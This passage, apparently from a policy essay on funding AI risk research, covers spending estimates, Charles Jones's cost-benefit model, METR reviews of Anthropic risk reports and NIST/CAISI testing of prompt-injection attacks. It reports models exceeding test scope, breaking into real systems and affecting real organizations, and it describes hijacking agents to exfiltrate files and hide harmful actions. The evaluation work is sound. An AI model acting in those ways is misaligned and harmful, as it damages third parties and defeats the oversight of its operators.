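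Results for direct grants to companies are more mixed. Scott Wallsten (2000) studied a federal programme for small businesses and found that the grants displaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell, in *Financing Innovation* (2017), studied the Department of Energy's branch of the same programme. Officials rank the applicants, so Howell could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. An early grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. The effect was largest for firms that had trouble raising money. The much larger second-stage grants did little.

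Public money seems to add the most when the recipient could not have found funding elsewhere. A federal grant to OpenAI for safety research would probably replace the company's own spending, while a grant to a doctoral student who wants to study how auditors behave probably would not replace other funding.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Tania Babina and colleagues, is the most relevant of these studies to the question about AI. It examines university researchers whose fields had sudden cuts in federal funding. Private money replaced part of the lost funding, and the researchers published less and patented more. Federal and private money can therefore buy different research even when the totals are similar. Knowledge about AI risk is valuable mainly when many people can use it, so this difference is a better argument for public funding than the amount of money is.

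In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated that federal civilian research returned between 140% and 210% in extra business productivity, averaged over subjects such as medicine, space and energy. They based the estimate on postwar changes in research appropriations at five large federal agencies, using only changes that Congress had not made in response to the economy. The figure is easy to misuse in arguments for funding AI risk research, because that research mainly prevents harm, and productivity statistics capture little of that benefit. Nobody has measured the return on AI risk research, which could be higher or lower.

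A shortage of researchers may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of any increase in federal research spending goes into higher pay for scientists, because training new ones takes years. He estimated that studies that ignored this overstated the benefits of the spending by as much as 30% to 50%. The problem is probably worse in AI safety, where a few hundred people have the relevant experience and companies pay them far more than a federal laboratory can. Using federal money to hire an experienced researcher away from another safety team adds little to the total amount of research. Fellowships for new doctoral students add people to the field, though only after several years.

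Philanthropists already pay for much of this research too. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, four times CAISI's annual budget. Arrow's theory allows for philanthropic funding, since he wrote that the money should come from the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", which describes a foundation quite well.

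One reason to doubt that foundations are enough is that they can close suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, and some researchers never received the money it had promised them. Federal funding is also unreliable, but it does not usually disappear so quickly.

The second reason is that much of the new philanthropic money comes from AI. Amodei's list of costly decisions includes a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If the fund spent even a small part of this on risk research, the spending could be many times CAISI's budget, which would be a serious objection to premise 3. But the researchers would then be funded by shares in a company whose products they study.

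### How much outsiders can find out

Outside researchers are at a disadvantage because AI companies own the frontier models and the computers that run them, and employ most of the people who know the models well. An academic who pays to use a model normally sees only its answers, not its internal computations, training data or unreleased versions.

In Nelson's history of the transistor, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted. The puzzle led Shockley to a new theory and eventually a Nobel Prize. This history suggests that understanding often follows practice, and that the people working most closely with a device are the first to see what needs explaining. Nelson favored universities and public laboratories because he thought they were more inclined to publish their findings, which lets many other people work on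 them.

Outsiders can do a good deal of research without special access. Desai and colleagues needed only modest computing power to show how poorly many safety benchmarks agree, and anyone can examine the internals of an open-weight model. But neither approach can establish whether a company's newest unreleased model is dangerous.

METR's work on Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its eight main claims include that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic acknowledged several limitations, including that models might recognize tests more often than the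 company believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason for reassurance as models become more capable.

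The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. They could also compare the internal report with the public one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that report would have supposed.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check whether its evidence was complete. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusion while Anthropic was checking the text. This is reassuring about their review, but the public could not easily learn of one that a company had blocked.

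Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. With that access, METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic about a different danger, AI systems automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

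More access did not remove the uncertainty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean anything more than that training taught the model to game them.

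This is probably the best support for premise 4. An evaluator with full access to a company's records would still lack a good method for interpreting them, and a university or NIST can work on methods without seeing the records. Such methods would also be public goods in the full sense, since every evaluator could use them.

Outsiders can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Rivals probably would not have given one another that kind of access.

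METR is a private nonprofit, so its success also supports the argument that the government need not do this work itself. But some evidence about public bodies comes from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, which tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, and that these actions affected real people and organizations.

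The institute had found a serious problem in a frontier model and published the finding. But the model could reach real organizations only because the institute had deliberately left it connected to the internet, as it usually did then. Public testers can evidently do useful work, but they can also cause harm if they lack the money or skill to test safely.

How a government spends the money also matters. Arrow thought that when nobody yet knows which approach will work, a funder should support a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in. AI risk research is still at that stage. But Arrow also cited the economist Charles Hitch's argument that governments tend to avoid risky projects and centralize too much. If Hitch is right, premise 4 is more plausible for many small university grants than for one large federal programme.

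### Who would act on the results

Research on AI can be out of date before it is published, because university projects take years and developers release new models every few months. Even METR's November review, which was quick by academic standards, was published almost four months after the models it assessed.

A score for a particular model loses most of its value when the company replaces the model, but a finding about methods lasts longer. Desai and colleagues got similar results for older and newer models. This suggests that CAISI should test current models while NSF funds work that should still be useful several model generations later.

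Even an accurate, timely result is worth nothing if it changes no one's decision. A hospital chain, for example, might be considering an AI system that would save it $100 million if it works but has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would cost $500 million. Without a test, adopting the system is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or $40 million on average, so the chain adopts it. With a perfect test, the chain would adopt the system only if it had no flaw, which is worth 0.9 × 100, or $90 million on average, so the test is worth $50 million.

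A test that caught only 60% of serious flaws, and never raised a false alarm, would still be worth $30 million. But if the chain had already signed the contract and would use the system regardless of the result, even a perfect test would be worth nothing.

Outside scrutiny has changed what people did in some recent cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour and found three occasions on which a model had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed records that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The British institute no longer allows internet access as a standard part of its cyber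 tests.

These decisions were all about testing and record-keeping, and the people who made them were already worried about safety. It is harder to find a case where outside research stopped or delayed a product a company wanted to sell. Even if METR believes that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, Anthropic set that threshold and decides what follows from it. CAISI has no power to act on its findings either.

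Companies and agencies can nevertheless adopt public research voluntarily. The April letter cites the wide adoption of NIST's framework for managing AI risks as proof that the agency's work is useful. Wide adoption shows that organizations want guidance from NIST. To show that the framework reduced harm, someone would have to compare the number of harmful incidents at similar organizations that did and did not adopt it.

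## How much to spend

In 2026, philanthropists, AI companies and governments will probably spend between $2 billion and $4 billion worldwide on AI risk research and related work, such as training new researchers. The range is wide because only philanthropists publish much about their spending. Companies seldom separate safety from the rest of their research budgets, and government agencies often pay for risk research out of general AI grants.

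### Current spending

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform updated on 1 November, lists thirteen philanthropic funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million.

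The total overstates what researchers will spend this year. It counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds organizations that make their own grants. It also includes money for events, advocacy and career advice. Large grants cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants by November.

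Sources give three different figures for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025. Its public database lists $324 million in its main AI fund. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. Manifund gives $409 million, which matches the combined total for the main AI fund and a second fund for catastrophic risks in general.

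The best available number for companies is a count of staff. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated how many people at the leading developers work on safety. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the estimate as about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The column doesn't define "safety", so the count may include people who moderate content as well as alignment researchers. If each person costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the four companies spend about $370 million a year on safety staff. Including the cost of computing power could easily double that.

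Governments appear to spend less than philanthropists. NIST has $55 million a year for AI, and the British institute roughly $80 million. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, once national institutes in several countries had joined the field. Philanthropy has probably moved back ahead, since Coefficient Giving's spending alone rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026.

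Counting papers avoids the problem of secret budgets. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to recognize articles on AI safety, broadly defined. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. It found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come.

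The conference count defines safety more narrowly, with separate categories for fairness and general reliability, but it finds a higher share, partly because it is more recent. ETO's data stop in 2023, just before the conference share began to rise quickly. ETO also covers AI papers in every field, including the many that apply AI to medicine or engineering, while researchers use the three conferences to present new methods.

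Neither share shows how the money is divided between safety and capability research. A capability paper may describe a training run that cost millions of dollars, while a safety paper may need only one doctoral student and a rented chip. Companies also keep much of their capability research secret, so their publications make them look more devoted to safety than they are. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, which counts those publications, describes the connection between its measure and what it is meant to capture as dubious.

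The conference data are more useful for finding what the spending totals miss. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 retrievable safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. Most of the others presumably came from university and company researchers on ordinary salaries and grants, so a list of safety philanthropists leaves them out. Across all years, 657 papers dealt with interpretability and only 26 with policy and governance. Governance researchers mostly publish elsewhere, but 26 is still very few.

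### A worked example

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out what the total should be. He begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. Jones uses this example to show that people will accept large economic losses to avoid dying, and that economists already have a method for deciding how large those losses should be. He doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

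American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost by using the value of a statistical life, which they put at about $10 million. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from a pollutant, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each American should be willing to pay up to 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove the risk. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. These are upper limits because they assume the money removes the whole risk.

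No research programme would do that. Consider one that costs $10 billion a year for ten years, or about $290 for each of 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if it lowers everyone's chance of death by 0.003 percentage points. How hard that is depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk the programme must remove to break even |
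|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 29% |

The benefit is proportional to the risk multiplied by the share of it that the programme removes, so being wrong by a factor of ten about either one has the same effect. If the programme removes 1% of a 1% risk, it is worth $340 billion, more than three times its cost. If either figure is 0.1% instead, the benefit falls to $34 billion, which is less than the programme costs. Surveys of researchers provide some evidence about the size of the risk, but there is almost no evidence about the share that research would remove.

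### Jones's model

Jones turns this reasoning into a choice between consuming income and spending it on mitigation, meaning anything that reduces the risk. A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on mitigation and consumes the rest, *c*. The extinction risk arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

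Here *u*(*c*) is the well-being from consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction given the spending, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending more lowers the first term and raises the second. The best amount satisfies the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of what the person would lose. If the right side is larger, the person should keep moving money into mitigation until the two are equal.

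Jones rearranges the condition so that it needs only three numbers. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, then *s*/(1 − *s*) equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption, which is $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

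Effectiveness will change as spending grows, so Jones also needs a function that links the two:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αNx*)

Jones sets *δ*₀, the risk without any spending, at 1%. Money can remove only a fraction *φ* of it, which he sets at one half, so the risk never falls below 0.5%. *N* is the number of people who pay, and *α* sets how quickly the removable part shrinks. To choose *α*, he asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on mitigation. His baseline answer is one half, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left.

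With these values, the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
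| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the recommended amount, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because reducing the risk takes less money. Very ineffective spending also lowers it, because the money is better spent on something else. The recommended amount drops to zero if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if only a tenth of the risk is removable.

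Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones, in an interview, put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

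### A problem with the costs

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to undercount the cost of mitigation. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years comes to about $88,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life ten years from now at about $6.8 million, after allowing for the years already lived and for discounting, so the reduction is worth about $23,000. A plan that costs almost four times its benefit cannot be the best one. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it seems to include the cost of only one of the ten years of mitigation.

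Charging for all ten has the same effect on recommended spending as dividing the risk by ten. The corrected model recommends spending 15.8% at a risk of 10%, and 8.3% at a risk of 5%. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, it recommends spending nothing. The risk at which any spending becomes worthwhile rises from about 0.24% to about 2.4%.

At an assumed risk of 5% or 10%, this model therefore still supports Jones's conclusion that the country should spend several percent of GDP, but at 1% it does not.

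A 1% risk could still justify some research, even though the corrected model puts the optimal spending at zero. That result depends on the function Jones chose, in which the first dollar does hardly more good than the trillionth. On his baseline numbers, the first $31 billion removes only about 0.07% of the removable risk. If $10 billion of research could remove 1% of the whole risk, it would be worth more than $200 billion, even at the discounted value of life.

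Jones's simpler calculation allows for cheap early reductions in risk, because it assumes that each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by a fixed percentage. Counting the cost of all ten years cuts its answer from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion a year. For a 1% risk, whether to spend nothing or $56 billion a year depends on how much the first few billion dollars can reduce the risk, and neither version of the calculation includes data on that.

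In a second economic model, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate how much consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to have the benefits of advanced AI without the danger. If the risk is 1%, the answer is at least 10%. The figure is high partly because they assume that very capable AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, which gives people a great deal to lose. They also compare the risky future with one in which the danger is certain to be gone, so legislators can't use the 10% to estimate how much a research grant would reduce the risk.

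### Rules of thumb

In a 2024 appeal, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They justified the fraction by the stakes and did not use a model or other calculation to derive it.

A fixed fraction is easy to remember, and the amount it requires grows automatically when a company spends more on capability. It would also be a very large change. If Olson's count is roughly right, the four companies would need about ten times as many safety staff to reach a third of their workforce. But a company could get partway there by relabelling capability work as safety work. The rule is even less useful for NIST. The agency's AI budget goes largely to measurement and testing, so the safety share may already exceed a third without any extra money from Congress.

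Older industries spend very different shares on safety, depending on what counts as safety spending. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016) that drug companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug that reaches the market, including spending on failed drugs but not the cost of capital. About $965 million of that, or 69%, goes to trials in people. These trials test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, so the share spent on safety alone is lower.

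Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration $280 million for research in FY2024, much of it on safety. That is about 7% of the $3.8 billion that Boeing alone spent on research and development in 2024. But Boeing's budget includes the work of proving to the government that its aircraft are safe, and outsiders can't easily separate that work from the rest of the design work.

In both industries, a company can't sell its product until a regulator has seen the evidence. This is probably why drug companies spend so much on trials, and it suggests that requiring AI companies to show evidence would raise private spending on safety more than recommending a fraction to spend would.

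### Disputed probabilities

Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked experts and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments to debate the question for several months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%.

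Even after months of argument, informed people's estimates differed by a factor of eight, and the corrected version of Jones's model would give opposite results for the two groups. More surveys seem unlikely to settle this soon. AI researchers know the technology but have no record of forecasting extinction, and forecasters' good records come from questions that resolve within a year or two.

The case for spending also rests on disasters short of extinction. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 1% of Americans would cause as many expected American deaths as an extinction event one-hundredth as likely. People who think extinction is far-fetched often take such disasters seriously. The case also holds without counting people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the people alive now, implies that governments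 should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's baseline also gives future generations no weight.

Another weakness is that the $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay workers accept for a slightly more dangerous job. Nobody has observed people paying to avoid a 1% chance that everyone dies. They might pay much more, or less, than a hundred times what they would pay to avoid a 0.01% chance of dying in an accident.

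### Whether money lowers the risk

Jones set both of his effectiveness numbers at one half and then varied them, without estimating them from any record of past research. His function also assumes that safety spending cannot make things worse, though critics of training from human feedback believe it already has once. If a tenth of a safety budget speeds up dangerous capabilities, the net benefit could be small or even negative.

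One answer is to spend in stages. A funder could pay several teams to develop ways of detecting hidden goals in a model, have someone else plant such goals in test models, and increase funding only for the methods that find them. The first stage is worth paying for even if most of the methods fail, because the funder learns whether to pay for the second. This favours starting well below any estimated optimum. The drawback is that staging takes time. Jones's baseline risk arrives in ten years, so a funder who takes five years to find out what works has only five left to use it.

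Mitigation in Jones's model also includes much more than research. His main precedent, the 4% of GDP lost during the pandemic, was the cost of people staying at home and included almost no spending on science. Stockpiling vaccines, securing power stations against hackers or delaying a profitable AI model would all count as mitigation, and some of these might reduce the risk more per dollar than research would. So even if 1% of GDP is the right amount to spend on mitigation, the right research budget may be different.

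### How fast the field can grow

At $1 million per researcher, 1% of American GDP would employ about 310,000 people, or 28 times the staff of the four companies in Olson's count. The field could not recruit that many within a decade. Goolsbee's work on scientists' pay suggests that much of a sudden increase in funding would go to raising the salaries of people already in the field.

Philanthropists have a smaller version of this problem. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time limits its impact and that it has more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for the same organization, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It says that without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

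A commenter on the post doubted this, naming five established organizations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires part-time evaluators who distribute millions after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving replied that some organizations want other donors, some uses of the money fall below its standard, and others are waiting for a review. These reasons depend partly on Coefficient Giving's own policies. A funder with lower standards could spend more quickly, but it is hard to know how much worse the results would be.

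The Survival and Flourishing Fund's experience in 2026 suggests that a funding round much larger than expected can cause problems. The fund recommended about $63 million in its main round, more than twice the top of its original estimate. According to Manifund, the head of the organization that runs the process acknowledged delays and confusion, and said that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

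Even so, the field has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose about sixfold in two years. Kairos, which helps new people enter AI safety, raised $50 million for two years, doubled in size within six months and planned to double again in the next six. Spending more on computing also requires fewer new people than spending more on salaries, so a team of ten can use a much larger budget if its experiments are expensive.

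Whether the growth lasts matters as much as its speed. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, then let it stagnate. Universities had put up buildings and trained young scientists, expecting further increases. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, 2009) describes how the slowdown hurt early-career researchers. The share of applications that won funding fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. A steady increase of 20% a year for a decade would multiply a budget by about six and give universities time to train people.

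### From an economy to an agency

A legislator could accept every number in Jones's paper and still not know how much to give CAISI. At $10 million a life, an extra $90 million for the centre would pay for itself if it lowered each American's risk of death by about 1 in 38 million. Such a small reduction seems achievable, but nobody could detect it, and supporters of vaccine research or bridge repair could make the same kind of claim. The calculation shows that the sum is small compared with what is at stake, but a legislator can't use it to choose between CAISI and a university programme, or between $100 million and $40 million.

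For an agency, it is more useful to start from the work and add up the cost. Suppose Congress wants CAISI to test ten frontier models a year. If each test needs eight people for a year at $300,000 each, plus $2 million of computing, the programme costs $44 million a year. A legislator can question each number, ask what CAISI would drop if it received half as much, and check a year later whether it tested the ten models.

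## Measurement and standards work at NIST

Ten tests a year would be of little use to people outside CAISI if they could not repeat the tests or judge how far to trust the scores. To produce a measurement others can rely on, NIST's researchers define the property they want to measure, build a test, check that it works, and compare results from several laboratories. If the results agree well enough, NIST publishes guidance, and its staff take the method to a standards body, where companies, governments and independent experts negotiate a common text.

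NIST has taken one AI property, resistance to prompt injection, through most of these steps. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An assistant that reads a customer's email may therefore follow the sender's instructions.

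### Defining the property and building a test

A definition has to specify what counts as an attack and how much the attacker knows. In a November draft, NIST (2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Knowledge matters because someone who knows which tools an assistant can use will write a better attack than someone who doesn't.

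CAISI based its test on AgentDojo, a free set of scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a workplace chat and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives an AI agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding scenarios with more serious harms. In one new scenario, the hidden instructions were to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger.

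CAISI and its British counterpart tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was among the most resistant to attack at the time. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. They then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other settings.

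The 11% mostly reflects how well Anthropic had dealt with known attacks. Criminals can write new ones, so the 81% is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time, and a buyer would want to know which ones.

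### Sampling error

Chance affects even a well-designed test. If an attack on an assistant succeeds in 10 of a laboratory's 100 test scenarios, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. This is roughly how much the result would vary from one random set of scenarios to another, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%.

Suppose a second assistant fails in 15 scenarios out of 100. The difference between the two is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.7, so the laboratory can't tell which assistant is safer. If it ran 1,000 scenarios on each and found the same rates, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and the first assistant would be clearly safer.

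NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of joint work by CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, distinguishes a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark from its expected performance on all questions of that kind. Evaluators often confuse the two. Running the same 100 scenarios ten times each measures the first precisely but helps less with the second, for which evaluators need new scenarios. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions even when there is no good evidence that they differ on the wider set.

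NIST tried its methods on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. One method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model, which can expose flaws in the benchmark. In GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

None of these statistics account for a new kind of attack. The jump from 11% to 81% is more than twenty times the example's 3-point standard error, and adding more scenarios with the old attacks would not have revealed it.

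### When tests disagree

NIST usually compares laboratories by having each one measure the same material, such as a steel sample. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the method depends too much on who uses it.

The nearest equivalent for prompt injection is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants attacked the same 13 models in 41 scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), some of them CAISI staff, analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

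These rates depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an attempt. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. They also broke every model at least once, and a company could use any of these figures in its advertising.

The 8.5% and CAISI's earlier 81% are even harder to compare, and a reader could not use them to tell which assistant was safer. CAISI reported the best attack that a skilled team could find against an older model, and its test did not require the agent to hide what it had done. The competition averaged all attempts by people of very different skill. But its attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which makes an attack easier than it usually is in practice.

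A standard would have to specify these choices. In the competition, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common, so a common test could draw its attacks mainly from those that beat the most resistant models. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own tests.

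CAISI has also built a program that searches for attacks automatically, keeping and altering the ones that work best. NIST's March slides describe it as a way to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break each model. Effort may be a better measure than success rate because it accounts for attackers who adapt, though the measurement would still depend on how good the search program is.

### From guidance to a standard

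In January 2026, CAISI published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its main readers are technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI systems. A buyer could use the guide to ask a vendor why it chose a benchmark and how uncertain the score is.

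The guide covers agents as well as chatbots, but not manual searches for new prompt injection attacks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also left adversarial testing and most agent-specific questions out of its July guide to good practice, and referred readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the agent questions. In March, NIST listed guidelines on agent security as forthcoming, after receiving about 400 responses to a request for information. CAISI has continued to issue drafts for comment, including the November guidance on measuring how much AI helps people, although ABC News reported that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

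Guidance becomes a standard only when a standards body adopts it. Most of these bodies are private, and their members usually have to reach consensus, which means resolving serious objections as well as winning a vote. NIST takes part as one expert organization among many and cannot order the others to accept its method.

To speed up standards development, NIST has started writing "zero drafts", which are detailed proposals that a standards body can begin from. NIST says it chooses a topic with outside help, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it, and submits the result to the standards body, which may change or reject it. Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, calls this work "pre-standardization" in the slide presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

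The pilot covers a general framework for testing AI systems and guidance on public documentation. The testing framework was still an outline in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), from the same month, is a first full draft of the documentation guidance. Its templates list what developers should disclose about a model or dataset, so that a buyer can compare two products in the same format.

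Neither draft would standardize a test for prompt injection. Such a test is more likely to come from NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). CAISI leads the initiative, which started in February and has three parts. First, NIST holds technical meetings and writes voluntary guidelines to help industry develop standards. Second, it works with developers on the protocols agents use to exchange information, while NSF funds open-source projects in the same area. Third, NIST researches agent security and identity, so that a bank's computer, for instance, could check whether an agent acts for the customer it names.

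Identity and permission controls would limit the damage from prompt injection but not prevent it. If an assistant has permission to read a customer's email but not to move money, a hidden instruction to make a payment will fail even if the assistant tries to follow it. These controls are probably easier to standardize than resistance to attacks, because an engineer can check what an assistant is permitted to do with much more certainty than how easily it can be fooled.

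### The AI Risk Management Framework

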